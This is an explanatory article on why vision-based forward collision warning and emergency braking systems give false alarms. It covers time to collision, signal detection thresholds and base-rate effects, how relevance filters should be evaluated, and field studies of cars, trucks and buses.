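# False alarms in vision-based crash warning systems, and what filtering out irrelevant scene content does to them

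## What is a crash warning system, and what counts as a false alarm?

A crash warning system uses sensors on a car to estimate whether the car is about to hit something and, if so, alerts the driver. The best-known kind, forward collision warning (FCW), monitors the road ahead and alerts the driver with a sound, a light or a vibration. Many cars pair it with automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes by itself when a crash seems imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. Transport Canada's *How this technology works* says the warning comes first and the brakes follow if the driver does not react in time.

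These systems use a camera, a radar or both. Mihalascu explains in *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?* that radar measures how far away an object is and how fast the gap is closing, while a camera is better suited to telling a cyclist from a van. Early systems relied mainly on radar. *Development of a Camera-Based Forward Collision Alert System*, an engineering paper from 2011, noted that no production car then used a camera as its only sensor for these alerts. Researchers have since proposed many camera-only designs, and Chitraranjan, Vipulananthan and Sritharan (2025) reviewed 31 of them in *Vision-Based Collision Warning Systems with Deep Learning*. A camera is cheap, and small enough to fit in a unit that owners can attach to an existing car. However, a camera-only system is less robust because it has no second sensor to check the camera's readings against.

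### From image to alert

In most systems, a neural network trained on labelled pictures finds the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in each video frame and draws a box around each one. A tracker then matches the boxes in one frame to those in the next, so that thirty boxes drawn around the same car in a second count as one car.

Next, the software estimates the distance to the object in each box. A single camera gives a flat picture, so the software infers distance from the camera's height above a road assumed to be flat, the size of the box, or a depth map from a second neural network. The change in distance over time gives the closing speed. The software also checks whether the object is in the path of the ego vehicle, the car that carries the camera. Finally, it combines this information into a single measure of danger and warns the driver if that measure crosses a threshold.

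Some designs rely on a single measure, which leads to errors. One that Chitraranjan and colleagues describe warns whenever an object comes within 15 metres. That distance is dangerous on a motorway but normal in a queue at traffic lights, so the system gives false warnings in slow traffic. A system that relies only on closing speed can miss real danger. If a driver follows a lorry far too closely but at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and the system gives no warning, even though light braking by the lorry could cause a crash. Chitraranjan and colleagues conclude that a system needs to use several measures together.

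Newer designs make the last steps of the chain more elaborate. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (2025) describes software that predicts the future path of every road user in view, computes a risk score from those paths, and compares the score with a threshold that changes with the situation. As in older designs, perception comes first, then prediction, then the comparison.

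### Time to collision

The standard measure of danger in a crash warning system is time to collision (TTC), the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which sets rules for automatic braking in cars and vans, defines it in nearly the same words.

For example, suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) is 30 metres behind another travelling at 10 metres per second. The gap closes at 10 metres per second, so if neither driver changes speed or direction, the time to collision (TTC) is 30 ÷ 10 = 3 seconds.

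Now suppose that the car in front was slowing for a side road and turns off a second and a half after the measurement. The gap has shrunk to 15 metres by then, but the lane is now empty and the car behind drives on. At the moment of measurement, both cases had the same gap, the same speeds and a TTC of 3 seconds. TTC describes what will happen if both cars keep moving as they are, and on real roads they often change speed or direction.

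A 3-second warning also leaves more room to brake than it may seem to. If the following driver takes one second to react, 20 metres remain, and braking at 2.5 metres per second squared (about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, or 0.25 g) is just enough to avoid contact. *Crash Warning System Interfaces* (Campbell, Richard and colleagues, 2007), a set of design guidelines written for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, gives a similar figure from test-track studies. Drivers told to brake normally, but at the last moment, for a stopped car ahead averaged 0.25 g from 45 mph (about 72 km/h). So an attentive driver might reasonably not have begun to brake when a 3-second warning sounds, and might not understand why it sounded.

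Designers disagree about where to set the warning threshold. Two of the systems that Chitraranjan and colleagues review warn at about 3 seconds. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) cites an NHTSA figure of 2.4 seconds for FCW, and sets its own "danger" level, at which a car might brake by itself, below 1.0 second. Warning earlier gives the driver more time but also produces more warnings about cars that were about to turn off anyway.

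A camera can estimate TTC without knowing the distance or the speed. An object's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so dividing that width by the rate at which it is growing gives the gap divided by the closing speed, which is TTC. In *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, Dagan, Mano and colleagues based their system on the size and position of vehicles in the image because a camera naturally measures those quantities.

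The method depends on very small differences. At a TTC of 3 seconds and 30 frames per second, a car 60 pixels wide in the image grows by only two-thirds of a pixel between frames, so a one-pixel wobble in the box around it can outweigh the real change. Systems that estimate distance first have the same problem. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2026) describes a system that estimates distance from number plates. The software smooths its estimates over time and treats very small closing speeds as zero, so that jitter in the image does not make a parked car seem to be approaching.

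### Models that go straight from video to risk

A crash anticipation model replaces most of the chain with one learned step that turns dashcam video into a running estimate of the chance of a crash. *BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the dashcam company Nexar, gives a typical definition of this estimate: the probability at each moment that the ego vehicle will be in a collision within a set time, given all the frames so far. The paper's model processes 16 small frames at a time and computes no explicit distance or TTC.

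An anticipation model still needs a threshold, because someone has to choose the probability at which the driver hears a warning. It differs from the chain in how danger is defined. In the chain, an engineer writes the definition ("TTC below 3 seconds, in our lane"). An anticipation model learns it from a large set of videos with and without crashes, and what it learns can be no better than the labels on those videos. The chain needs crash videos only for testing. Its warnings are also easier to explain afterwards, since an engineer can look up which box set off the warning and what distance the software gave it.

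### Hits, misses and two kinds of false alarm

Either kind of system can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Campbell and colleagues set out the four outcomes in a grid, here in plainer words:

| | A crash threatens | No crash threatens |
|---|---|---|
| **The system warns** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The system stays silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

Correct silence makes up nearly all of driving, and nobody notices it.

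A false alarm is any warning given when a crash was unlikely even if the driver had done nothing. Some false alarms, called spurious alerts, occur when there is no relevant object. For example, the detector may draw a box around a bridge's shadow on the road, causing the car to beep. Metal plates are another cause, common enough that the US standard for automatic braking in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations) defines the "steel trench plate" that road crews lay over damaged pavement.

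The car that turned off into the side road would have produced a nuisance alert, which is a false alarm about a real object that was correctly detected and measured but posed no threat. A better detector prevents false alarms caused by shadows, but it wouldn't prevent this one, because the detector made no mistake. To avoid this alert, the system would need more information, such as the other driver's intention or whether its own driver was already watching and ready to brake.

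Studies define "false alarm" and "nuisance warning" differently, so two studies can report very different "nuisance" rates for the same car. Campbell and colleagues use "false alarm" only for warnings without an appropriate stimulus, including those triggered by a guardrail, a lamp post or a car outside the driver's path. In their "nuisance warning", the stimulus is appropriate but the driver finds the warning inappropriate, for example because of its timing, loudness or frequency, so the classification depends partly on the driver's mood. A warning about a car in the next lane is therefore a false alarm in their scheme but a nuisance alert under the definition above.

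Researchers summarise the four outcomes with three ratios:

- Recall is the share of real threats that the system warned of.
- Precision is the share of warnings that concerned a real threat.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe situations that set off a warning.

Suppose a tester shows a system 100 video clips, 50 that end in a crash and 50 that do not, and it warns on 45 of the crash clips and 10 of the safe ones. Recall is 45 out of 50, or 90%. Precision is 45 out of 55, about 82%. The false positive rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. (Half of all situations do not end in a crash on real roads, of course, and with threats so much rarer the same system would have far lower precision.)

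None of these numbers is very informative alone. Chitraranjan and colleagues found that only two of the 16 chain-type designs in their review came with a numerical test of the warnings themselves. One of the two, tested on Korean highways, had a precision of 96.36% but no published recall. A system that warned only when a crash was certain, and missed nearly everything else, could have the same precision. Raising either precision or recall usually lowers the other. Goldshmidt and colleagues labelled the video just before each crash as dangerous in training. When they lengthened the labelled stretch from 1 second to 2, recall rose from 0.896 to 0.964 and precision fell from 0.792 to 0.741.

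The meaning of a false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per clip or per frame. An error rate of one percent may be tolerable for safe clips, but for safe frames, at 30 frames per second, it means a false trigger about every three seconds, unless the software waits for several in a row. Some test sets also lack the separate safe clips needed to calculate the rate. Goldshmidt and colleagues point out that this is true of two widely used collections of crash videos, DoTA and DADA-2000, and had to cut safe stretches from the early seconds of crash videos instead.

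### Why "false" is hard to establish

All of these ratios assume that someone knows which warnings were false. That is easy enough to judge for a recorded crash, but often impossible to be sure of in ordinary traffic, because a good warning can prevent the crash that would have shown it was right. If the system beeps 3 seconds before a predicted collision and the driver brakes, nothing happens. The alarm was false if the car in front would have turned off anyway, but otherwise it may have prevented a crash. The record of the drive looks the same either way, so a researcher who counted every warning without a crash as false would include the warnings that worked.

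One way around this is to have people judge each warning. For *Evaluating the Associations between Forward Collision Warning Severity and Driving Context*, analysts watched footage of the road and cabin from more than 2,000 warnings in everyday driving and rated how likely a crash had been each time. This is probably the best anyone can do with real traffic, but the ratings are opinions about crashes that did not happen.

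Goldshmidt and colleagues count a near-miss as a real threat if the driver escaped it by an emergency manoeuvre. Counting only crashes would wrongly label many such events safe. However, their rule can also label a harmless scene a real threat if the driver swerves in panic when there is little danger. It is also not obvious when a threat begins. The same team asked ten people with defensive-driving certificates to watch videos of 726 collisions and mark the moment at which they would act. The median was 1.70 seconds before impact, and the middle 90% of marks ranged from 0.70 to 3.47 seconds. A warning 3 seconds before impact would therefore be too early by most of those marks, though timely by some.

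The United Nations regulation describes false alarms from the driver's point of view, as warnings and braking "in situations where the driver would not recognise an impending collision". This is a sensible description of what annoys people, but it is an odd test if read literally. It would include warnings given to a driver who misses the danger while looking at a phone, which are the warnings the system exists to give.

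### An unneeded sound and unneeded braking

FCW and AEB can share a camera, a processing chain and a TTC estimate, but the reasons to avoid false activations are very different for each. A false warning briefly irritates the driver, and if it happens often enough, the driver loses patience. The current UN text, reproduced in the Australian Government's consultation draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), says that false warnings or false braking should not reach the point where they encourage drivers to switch the system off.

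A false alarm can slow the car sharply if the system brakes automatically. The United Nations regulation requires a braking demand of at least 5 metres per second squared once the system has detected a possible imminent collision. One second of braking at that rate slows a car from 72 km/h to 54 km/h, and when the alarm is false, the driver behind can see no reason for it. Mihalascu notes that unneeded braking can surprise the driver and create a hazard. France told a UN working group in September 2025 that its market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports of such braking, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025).

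The regulation's wording reflects the difference by requiring manufacturers to "minimise" warnings but "avoid" braking when no collision is impending. The US rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024), includes two tests for false activation.

Systems can deal with this by braking later than they warn. Under the UN regulation, the warning for a car ahead must come at least 0.8 seconds before the braking, where the system can foresee the collision that early. In the example of the two cars, a system that warned at 3 seconds and braked at 1 would have beeped at the car that turned off but never braked for it, because that car left the lane when the predicted collision was still 1.5 seconds away. If it had stayed in the lane, the brakes would have come on with 10 metres left and a closing speed of 10 metres per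 second. Braking at 5 metres per second squared would take exactly 10 metres to bring that closing speed to zero, assuming a dry road and brakes that take full effect immediately.

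## Why are most warnings false even when the system is accurate?

Crashes are so rare that even a small error rate in safe situations produces far more false alarms than there are crashes to warn about. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made this argument about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. They accepted that engineers had built sensitive alarms with high detection rates and low false alarm rates, but argued that the chance that a collision is coming when such an alarm sounds can still be quite low. This is because collisions have a low base rate, meaning they are a small share of all the situations a system judges.

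### The calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a warning is true. That chance is the system's precision:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 close approaches to another vehicle would end in a crash, and that a system correctly flags 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million close approaches, 100 would end in a crash, and the system flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 safe approaches, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,098 warnings, 99 are true, or about 1%.

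Catching the hundredth crash would hardly change that figure. Almost all of the improvement has to come from raising fewer false alarms in safe situations. For half of the warnings to be true, the system could raise only 99 false alarms alongside its 99 hits, so its false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

For the same reason, a system can score well on a set of test clips and still give mostly false warnings on the road. The imaginary system that warned on 45 of 50 crash clips and 10 of 50 safe ones had a precision of 82%. With the same recall and false positive rate but a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about one in 2,200 of its warnings would be true.

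Crashes are rare enough that even an accurate system can give mostly false warnings. Smith and Zhang (2004), in *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 9)*, a review for a US government research programme, cite an estimate that a vehicle has a 0.09 probability of striking another in a police-reported rear-end crash during its working life, which averages 11.5 years. Another estimate they cite is that a person has a rear-end collision about once in 25 years. The review also cites a guideline, J2400, that recommends less than one nuisance alert a week. Over those 25 years, a system that gave one a week and caught every crash would give 1,300 false alarms and one true warning.

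### Evidence and thresholds

Requiring stronger evidence before warning reduces false alarms, but it also makes the system miss more real dangers. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s to measure how well receivers detected noisy radio signals, describes this tradeoff.

Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of someone out on a very foggy night who hears what may be footsteps and sees a vague shape ahead. In the theory, these clues add up to a single number, the strength of the evidence that somebody is there. The number varies between occasions even when the facts are the same, because the fog and the sounds vary, but on average it is higher when somebody is there.

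A crash warning system might compute a risk score from the video. On a graph, the scores from safe situations form one bell curve, and the scores from real threats form another further to the right. The curves overlap because a car slowing for a side road can look just like a car slowing for stopped traffic.

Two quantities then determine how the system performs. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), measures how good the evidence is. It is the distance between the centres of the two curves divided by their standard deviation (the usual measure of a curve's width, which the basic theory assumes is the same for both). The criterion is the threshold score above which the system warns. A designer can move the threshold without changing the curves. Raising it gives fewer false alarms but more misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

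### The best threshold

Where the threshold should go depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of error is. If hits and correct silences cost nothing, Landy's formula for the best threshold reduces to this rule:

warn if (likelihood of this evidence given a threat ÷ likelihood of this evidence given no threat) ≥ [(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate] × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Landy points out that airport baggage screeners face two conflicting pressures on their threshold for raising an alarm. Bombs are very rare, which pushes the threshold up, but missing one is disastrous, which pushes it down. Crash warning systems face the same difficulty.

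Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017), in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, give an equivalent rule for software that already has an estimate of the probability of a crash:

warn if probability of a crash > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a miss + cost of a false alarm)

This version doesn't include the base rate separately because the probability of a crash already reflects it. Motro and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a missed collision might be 10 times as bad as a false alarm. The system should then warn whenever the chance of a crash exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the cut-off falls to about 0.1%.

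So a system that follows the rule perfectly can still give mostly false alarms. The 99%-and-1% system above has a d′ of about 4.65, if its scores follow the theory's bell curves. The table shows the best threshold for that system under three assumptions about how serious a miss is, again for a million close approaches of which 100 would end in a crash.

| A miss is as bad as | Crashes caught | Crashes missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that are true |
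|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 80 | 20 | about 70 | 54% |
| 1,000 false alarms | 97 | 3 | about 2,400 | 4% |
| 10,000 false alarms | 99 | 1 | about 10,000 | 1% |

Someone who thinks a missed crash is 1,000 times as bad as an unneeded beep should want a system whose warnings are 96% false. That isn't absurd, given how little one beep costs. (The exact figures depend on the far tails of the curves, where real scores may not follow the theory. A metal plate that the software confidently mistakes for a car would put an extra bump in the safe curve, well above any sensible threshold.)

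The rule also needs a good estimate of the probability of a collision, which is harder to provide as the cut-off falls. Motro and colleagues favour Monte Carlo sampling, which simulates many random futures for the two vehicles and calculates the share that end in a collision. A few dozen simulated futures might be enough for a cut-off of 9%, but they cannot distinguish a 0.05% chance from a 0.2% one. Motro and colleagues found that keeping the alarm close to the ideal takes more samples as the penalty assigned to a miss rises.

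A more basic problem with treating the costs as fixed is that the formula assumes a single decision-maker. A crash warning goes to a driver, who decides what to do and may start ignoring the warnings after too many false alarms. In *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds*, Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues (2000) tested a version of the theory that treats the driver and the warning system as a team of two decision-makers. They paid drivers to make safe overtaking decisions in a simulator that warned when the gap was probably too small.

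The threshold from ordinary signal detection theory produced no misses but frequent false alarms. The stricter threshold from the team version produced some misses and no false alarms, and drivers did best with it. The ordinary threshold still beat a control setting that never warned, although four of the ten drivers sometimes ignored its warnings and tried risky passes, possibly because of earlier false alarms, according to Lehto and colleagues. The experiment was small, and drivers risked money rather than injury, but it suggests that a false alarm somewhat reduces drivers' attention to the next warning. Accounting for that effect would justify a higher threshold than the simple formula gives.

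### A better filter or a stricter threshold

Only better evidence can reduce both errors at once, because it moves the two curves apart. If it raised d′ from 4.65 to 6.05 and a miss still counted as 1,000 false alarms, the best threshold would give about 330 false alarms in the million approaches instead of 2,400, and would miss fewer than one of the 100 crashes instead of three. A somewhat higher threshold would meet the earlier target of 99 hits with 99 false alarms. With the original evidence, making half of the warnings true requires a threshold so high that the system misses about 19 of the 100 crashes.

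Information about the driver can also help reduce false alarms. *Tuning Collision Warning Algorithms to Individual Drivers* (2014) considers how late a system can warn drivers who react at different speeds. Its method fixes the share of possible collisions that get no warning at a small number, such as 1%, and then minimises false alarms. A system that uses only the range of reaction times across the population has to warn early enough for slow drivers, so it also warns quick drivers who would have braked in time anyway. Using each driver's own reaction times lowers the false alarm rate for the same accident risk. It can also lower both together, though there is still a trade-off between them.

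A relevance filter is any step that removes or plays down objects, image regions or situations judged not to threaten the ego vehicle. It too must separate threats from harmless situations better than the system's existing score does. If it only removes the lowest-scoring warnings, it has the same effect as raising the warning threshold.

The difference is easy to miss in published results. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the false alarms from the 99%-and-1% system and loses 5 of the 99 true warnings. Precision rises from 1% to almost 9%, but raising the threshold until 90% of the false alarms disappeared would also leave 94 crashes caught, so the filter adds nothing. It would be a real improvement if it lost only one true warning.

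A filtered system should be compared with the unfiltered system at a stricter threshold, on the same recordings, because higher precision or fewer false alarms alone don't show that the filter works. If it does work, the filtered system should catch more real threats at the same false positive rate, or give fewer false alarms at the same recall. The recordings must also contain enough crashes to show the difference. In a test with 50 crash clips, the useless filter above would lose two or three and the useful one would lose one or none, a difference that could easily be chance.

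If a filter removes many false alarms but few correct warnings, the designer can lower the warning threshold to make the rest of the system more sensitive and still have fewer false alarms than before. Any extra crashes the system catches come from the lower threshold, because the filter can only suppress warnings.

The base rate and the false positive rate can also mislead, because they depend on which situations are counted. Suppose a filter discards 500,000 of the million close approaches, all of them so clearly safe that the system would never have warned about them. The driver hears the same warnings as before, but the base rate among the remaining situations doubles. The false positive rate also doubles, from 1% to 2%, because the same 9,999 false alarms now come from half as many safe situations.

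### Whether a close call counts

All of these figures count a warning as true only if a crash would have followed, which may be too narrow a standard. *Edge-Based Collision Avoidance for Vehicles and Vulnerable Users* (2019), for example, describes a system test that counts any alert about two road users who do not collide as a false positive, even if the alert prevented the crash.

The choice of standard changes the numbers greatly. In the 100-Car study, researchers fitted cars with cameras and sensors and recorded about two million miles of everyday driving. Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005) defines a crash as any physical contact, even with a kerb. A near-crash requires a rapid, severe manoeuvre to avoid a crash, and an incident requires a milder one. In *Analyses of Rear-End Crashes and Near-Crashes* (2007), Lee, Llaneras and colleagues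 counted 15 crashes, 380 near-crashes and 5,783 incidents in which the driver came into conflict with the vehicle ahead.

The next table applies those proportions to the original example, with recall still at 99% and the false positive rate still at 1%.

| What counts as a real threat | Threats per million close approaches | True warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
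| Crashes | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Crashes and near-crashes | 2,633 | 2,607 | 9,974 | 21% |
| Crashes, near-crashes and incidents | 41,187 | 40,775 | 9,588 | 81% |

The last row is optimistic because mild incidents look much more like ordinary driving than crashes do, so no system is likely to detect them while keeping both error rates at 1%. The proportions are also based on only 15 crashes and on researchers' judgements of severity. NSTSCE, a transport safety research centre, notes that near-crashes are difficult to define and their severity is difficult to rate.

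Smith and Zhang accept that near misses can warrant an alert, but argue that nuisance alerts at more than one an hour would still outnumber appropriate ones "by several orders of magnitude". The gap appears smaller in the 100-Car study, which recorded 395 rear-end crashes and near-crashes in about 42,000 hours of driving, or about one every 106 hours. One nuisance alert an hour would outnumber these events by about a hundred to one, or about seven to one if incidents count too. Measurements are needed to show how often real cars give unneeded warnings and how drivers react to those they can understand.

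Threat can also be a matter of degree. *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) gives each event a value between 0 (no threat) and 1 (certain threat). A warning about an event with a value of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a hit and 0.2 of a false alarm, and silence would count as 0.8 of a miss. The paper applies this to false alarms that Farber and Paley had called "acceptable", which sound when a situation falls just short of the collision threshold. These alerts remind the driver what the warning sounds like and show that the system still works. Standard theory counts them as errors, but the fuzzy version counts them mostly as hits.

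The drawback is that someone has to choose the values. If a near-crash is worth 0.8, an incident 0.3 and everything else nothing, the system in the last row of the table scores 27% instead of 81%. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock concede that such choices can be subjective but note that a sharp cut-off is often arbitrary too. For relevance filters, the choice matters most when it changes between tests. A filter judged only on crashes could suppress every near-crash warning without lowering recall, so a fair comparison needs one definition of a threat, fixed before the filter is applied.

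## How often do warnings in real cars turn out to be false alarms?

In most field studies of crash warnings, the large majority of warnings are false alarms. *Driver Behavior in Response to Forward Collision Warnings Considering Driving Context* (Zhao, Pipkorn and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 Tesla Model S and Model X owners, who drove about 27,000 miles and received 1,429 forward collision warnings (FCWs). A trained coder watched video of the road from 20 seconds before each warning to 10 seconds after it and judged how likely a crash had been when the warning sounded.

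The coder thought a crash was unlikely in 66.7% of cases and saw no relevant vehicle in another 22.2%. The MIT researchers call this second group "nuisance" alerts, but they are spurious alerts under the definitions above. Both groups are false alarms, and together they make up 89% of the warnings. A crash was possible but not imminent in 7.8% of cases, and imminent in 2.3%.

That works out to one false alarm about every 21 miles. Someone who drove 250 miles a week would hear about 12 in that time, while the J2400 guideline recommends less than one nuisance alert a week. The same driver would get a warning of an imminent crash about once every three weeks. These rates are averages. Drivers received a mean of 99 warnings each, with a standard deviation of 113, so a few must have heard far more than the rest.

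*Evaluating the Associations between Forward Collision Warning Severity and Driving Context*, an earlier study by Seaman, Gershon and colleagues, applied the same four ratings to 2,033 warnings in two other models, a 2016 Range Rover Evoque and a 2017 Volvo S90. Only nine were for a crash that was possible and imminent.

| Rating | Tesla Model S/X | Range Rover Evoque | Volvo S90 |
|---|---|---|---|
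| No relevant vehicle (spurious) | 22.2% | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| Crash unlikely | 66.7% | 94.7% | 57.2% |
| Crash possible but not imminent | 7.8% | 4.2% | 31.3% |
| Crash possible and imminent | 2.3% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| **All false alarms (first two rows)** | **88.9%** | **95.6%** | **66.7%** |
| Number of warnings | 1,429 | 1,790 | 243 |

(The published Tesla percentages add up to 99%.)

The Evoque and the Volvo gave almost the same number of warnings about possible crashes, 79 and 81, and similar numbers of spurious alerts, 15 and 23. The Evoque looks much worse nearly entirely because it gave about 1,550 extra warnings about situations where a crash was unlikely. If the two cars covered similar distances in similar traffic, those extra warnings brought no benefit. However, the counts are not adjusted for mileage, and one of the paper's reviewers pointed out that drivers can usually change how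 sensitive the warning is.

The share of true warnings in the table also depends heavily on what counts as true. A third of the Volvo's warnings were true counting any possible crash, but only 2% were counting only imminent ones. The lower figure is closer to what one would expect given how rare crashes are.

### How far to trust the ratings

Seaman and colleagues agreed as a team on the nine imminent cases, but most of the other ratings are one analyst's judgment. Other analysts reviewed 15% of the notes on driving conditions and seemed to agree with them, though nobody formally measured the agreement.

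Drivers' braking provides some evidence that the ratings reflect real differences in danger. Zhao and colleagues found that drivers of the Teslas slowed by about 14 mph around warnings of a possible crash, with braking that peaked at 0.4 g, compared with 7 mph when a crash was unlikely and 4 mph when the alert was spurious. This evidence isn't fully independent of the ratings, because a coder who sees the car brake hard in the video may rate the situation as more dangerous.

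A harder problem is that drivers often react before the warning. The Tesla drivers started looking at the road more as early as 10 seconds before it sounded and began to slow about a second before. A situation may therefore look harmless when the warning sounds because the driver has already dealt with it. Such a warning would be unnecessary but not a false alarm in the sense used here, because a crash might have followed if the driver had done nothing.

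False alarms may be common, at least in lorries. In *An investigation of truck drivers' behaviour*, Schindler, Bianchi Piccinini and Decoster (2025) analysed tens of thousands of logged events from Volvo and Renault lorries in France and Germany, and found that drivers had already braked before the collision warning in 76.6% of cases. The lorries only logged events in which the system went on to brake, so the figure is weak evidence about milder warnings. It may also not apply to cars. Schindler and colleagues cite an American study of passenger cars in which drivers were already slowing before the system intervened in only 32.7% of events.

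The samples are narrow too. Thirteen of the 14 Tesla owners were men, and all had chosen to buy an expensive car with a lot of driver assistance. Seaman and colleagues studied 37 drivers and, according to one reviewer, excluded people with accidents or traffic violations. Careful drivers may get into fewer real conflicts, which would raise the share of warnings that are false. The software in the Evoque and the Volvo is also several years old. The same is probably true of the Teslas, since their recordings come from a project that MIT described in 2019.

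All of these studies started with the warnings and checked whether each one was justified. Nobody searched the rest of the driving for threats that the car missed, so the studies can estimate precision but not recall.

### Trucks and buses

The largest of these studies, *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Grove, Atwood and colleagues, 2016), followed 169 drivers and 150 heavy trucks from seven American companies for up to a year. The trucks covered more than 3 million miles and logged about 885,000 alerts and brake activations. Each truck carried one of two commercial systems, called A and B in the study. Both used forward radar to detect possible collisions, so their errors are not always the same as a camera's.

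The systems gave several kinds of alert. A following distance alert tells the driver that the truck is closing in on the vehicle ahead. An impact alert is more urgent and most like an ordinary FCW. It typically sounds at a time to collision (TTC) of 2.0 to 2.5 seconds. A stationary object alert is similarly urgent but warns of an object that isn't moving. If the danger grows, automatic emergency braking (AEB) follows.

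The researchers reviewed video of every impact alert and AEB activation, plus a sample of the other alerts, and sorted them into three groups. In the first, the driver had to act to avoid a crash. In the second, the radar was tracking a real vehicle or object in the truck's lane, but the driver did not need to act. The third group, which they call "false", includes alerts triggered by objects such as bridges but also by vehicles in other lanes, so it mixes spurious alerts with some nuisance alerts.

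| Type of alert | System | Driver had to act | Real object in lane, no need to act | Wrong object or wrong lane | Alerts per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | A | 31% | 68% | 0.4% | under 1 |
| AEB | B | 60% | 13% | 27% | under 1 |
| Impact alert | A | 9% | 87% | 4% | 3 |
| Impact alert | B | 15% | 70% | 15% | 2 |
| Stationary object alert | A | 0% | 2% | 98% | 23 |
| Stationary object alert | B | 0% | 3% | 97% | 7 |
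| Following distance alert | A | 0.6% | 97% | 3% | 720 |
| Following distance alert | B | 0.1% | 99% | 0.7% | 429 |

Between 85% and 91% of impact alerts came when the driver did not need to act, which is similar to the Teslas' 89%. Alerts about following distance don't belong in that total because they are advice to leave more room, and a driver can be too close to the vehicle ahead without being about to hit it.

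Of the 454 stationary object alerts that Grove and colleagues reviewed, 442 concerned the wrong object and none came before a real conflict. A driver on an 11-hour shift would hear an average of about 2.5 of these alerts with system A and 0.8 with system B, although five drivers with unusually high rates raised the average for A. At the time, these systems were not designed to brake for stationary objects, so mistaking a bridge for an obstacle usually only caused an unneeded sound.

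Which system braked better depends on what counts as a mistake. System B braked for the wrong object in 8 of its 30 activations, and system A in only 1 of 234. But if every unneeded activation counts as a mistake, A did worse, with 69% of its activations unneeded against 40% of B's. System B's eight wrong-object activations lasted 0.29 seconds on average and slowed the trucks by about 3 mph. Because B activated only 30 times, its true rate of braking for the wrong object could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%.

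Newer trucks still give frequent alerts. In a later field test, 117 trucks, nearly all from model years 2018 to 2023, logged 236,665 forward alerts and activations in 31,713 hours, or about 7.5 an hour (Svenson, 2025, *NHTSA Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Research*). This rate is no lower than in the older trucks, but Svenson does not report how many were false, and the newer systems may count alerts differently.

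More recently, Gong and Wang (2026), in *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, examined recordings made between December 2023 and May 2026 on 20 Volvo city buses in London. The buses combined radar with a camera, and their AEB ran in shadow mode, so it logged when it would have braked but did not intervene. Gong and Wang found 123 times when it would have braked appreciably at more than 10 km/h, and classed 63 (51%) as false activations.

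Gong and Wang classified activations by a fixed rule instead of human judgment. They counted an activation as false if the time to collision (TTC) was still above a threshold, or if the driver did not brake within 1.2 seconds. The threshold was 1.4 seconds at low speeds and rose with speed. The braking test is questionable, because a driver who has not noticed a pedestrian will not brake even though the threat is real. Without that test, 42 of the 123 activations (34%) would count as false. That could be an underestimate, since more than half of the activations had no usable TTC and so could not be counted as false under the TTC test. Gong and Wang had video of only one activation, which showed a real threat.

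Two buses accounted for 38 of the 63 false activations, while five others had activations but no false ones and six had no activations. A badly aligned sensor or a difficult route could cause this concentration. Either way, a fleet average is a poor guide to what a particular driver will experience, as the large differences between the Tesla drivers also suggest.

### What sets off the false alarms

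A relevance filter has to recognise whatever causes these alerts. The main causes in the field studies were as follows.

| Trigger | Where researchers found it | Type of false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the next lane, including oncoming traffic | Teslas; trucks (radar) | Nuisance |
| Slower vehicle that the driver is approaching or overtaking under control | Trucks (radar) | Nuisance |
| Real object ahead, but still too far away to justify braking | London buses (radar and camera) | Nuisance |
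| Overpasses and overhead signs | Trucks (radar) | Spurious |
| Guardrails and roadside signs, especially on curves | Trucks (radar) | Spurious |
| Shiny tar, snow and old lane markings | Trucks (camera-based lane departure warnings) | Spurious |

Vehicles to the side are an obvious thing to filter out. Zhao and colleagues recorded an adjacent vehicle in 70.7% of the false alarms but in only 1.3% of the warnings about a possible crash. For oncoming vehicles in the neighbouring lane, the figures were 12.1% and zero. The 1.3% seems too low, because busy motorways often have a car in the next lane. The coder may have noted adjacent vehicles mainly when they seemed to have triggered the warning.

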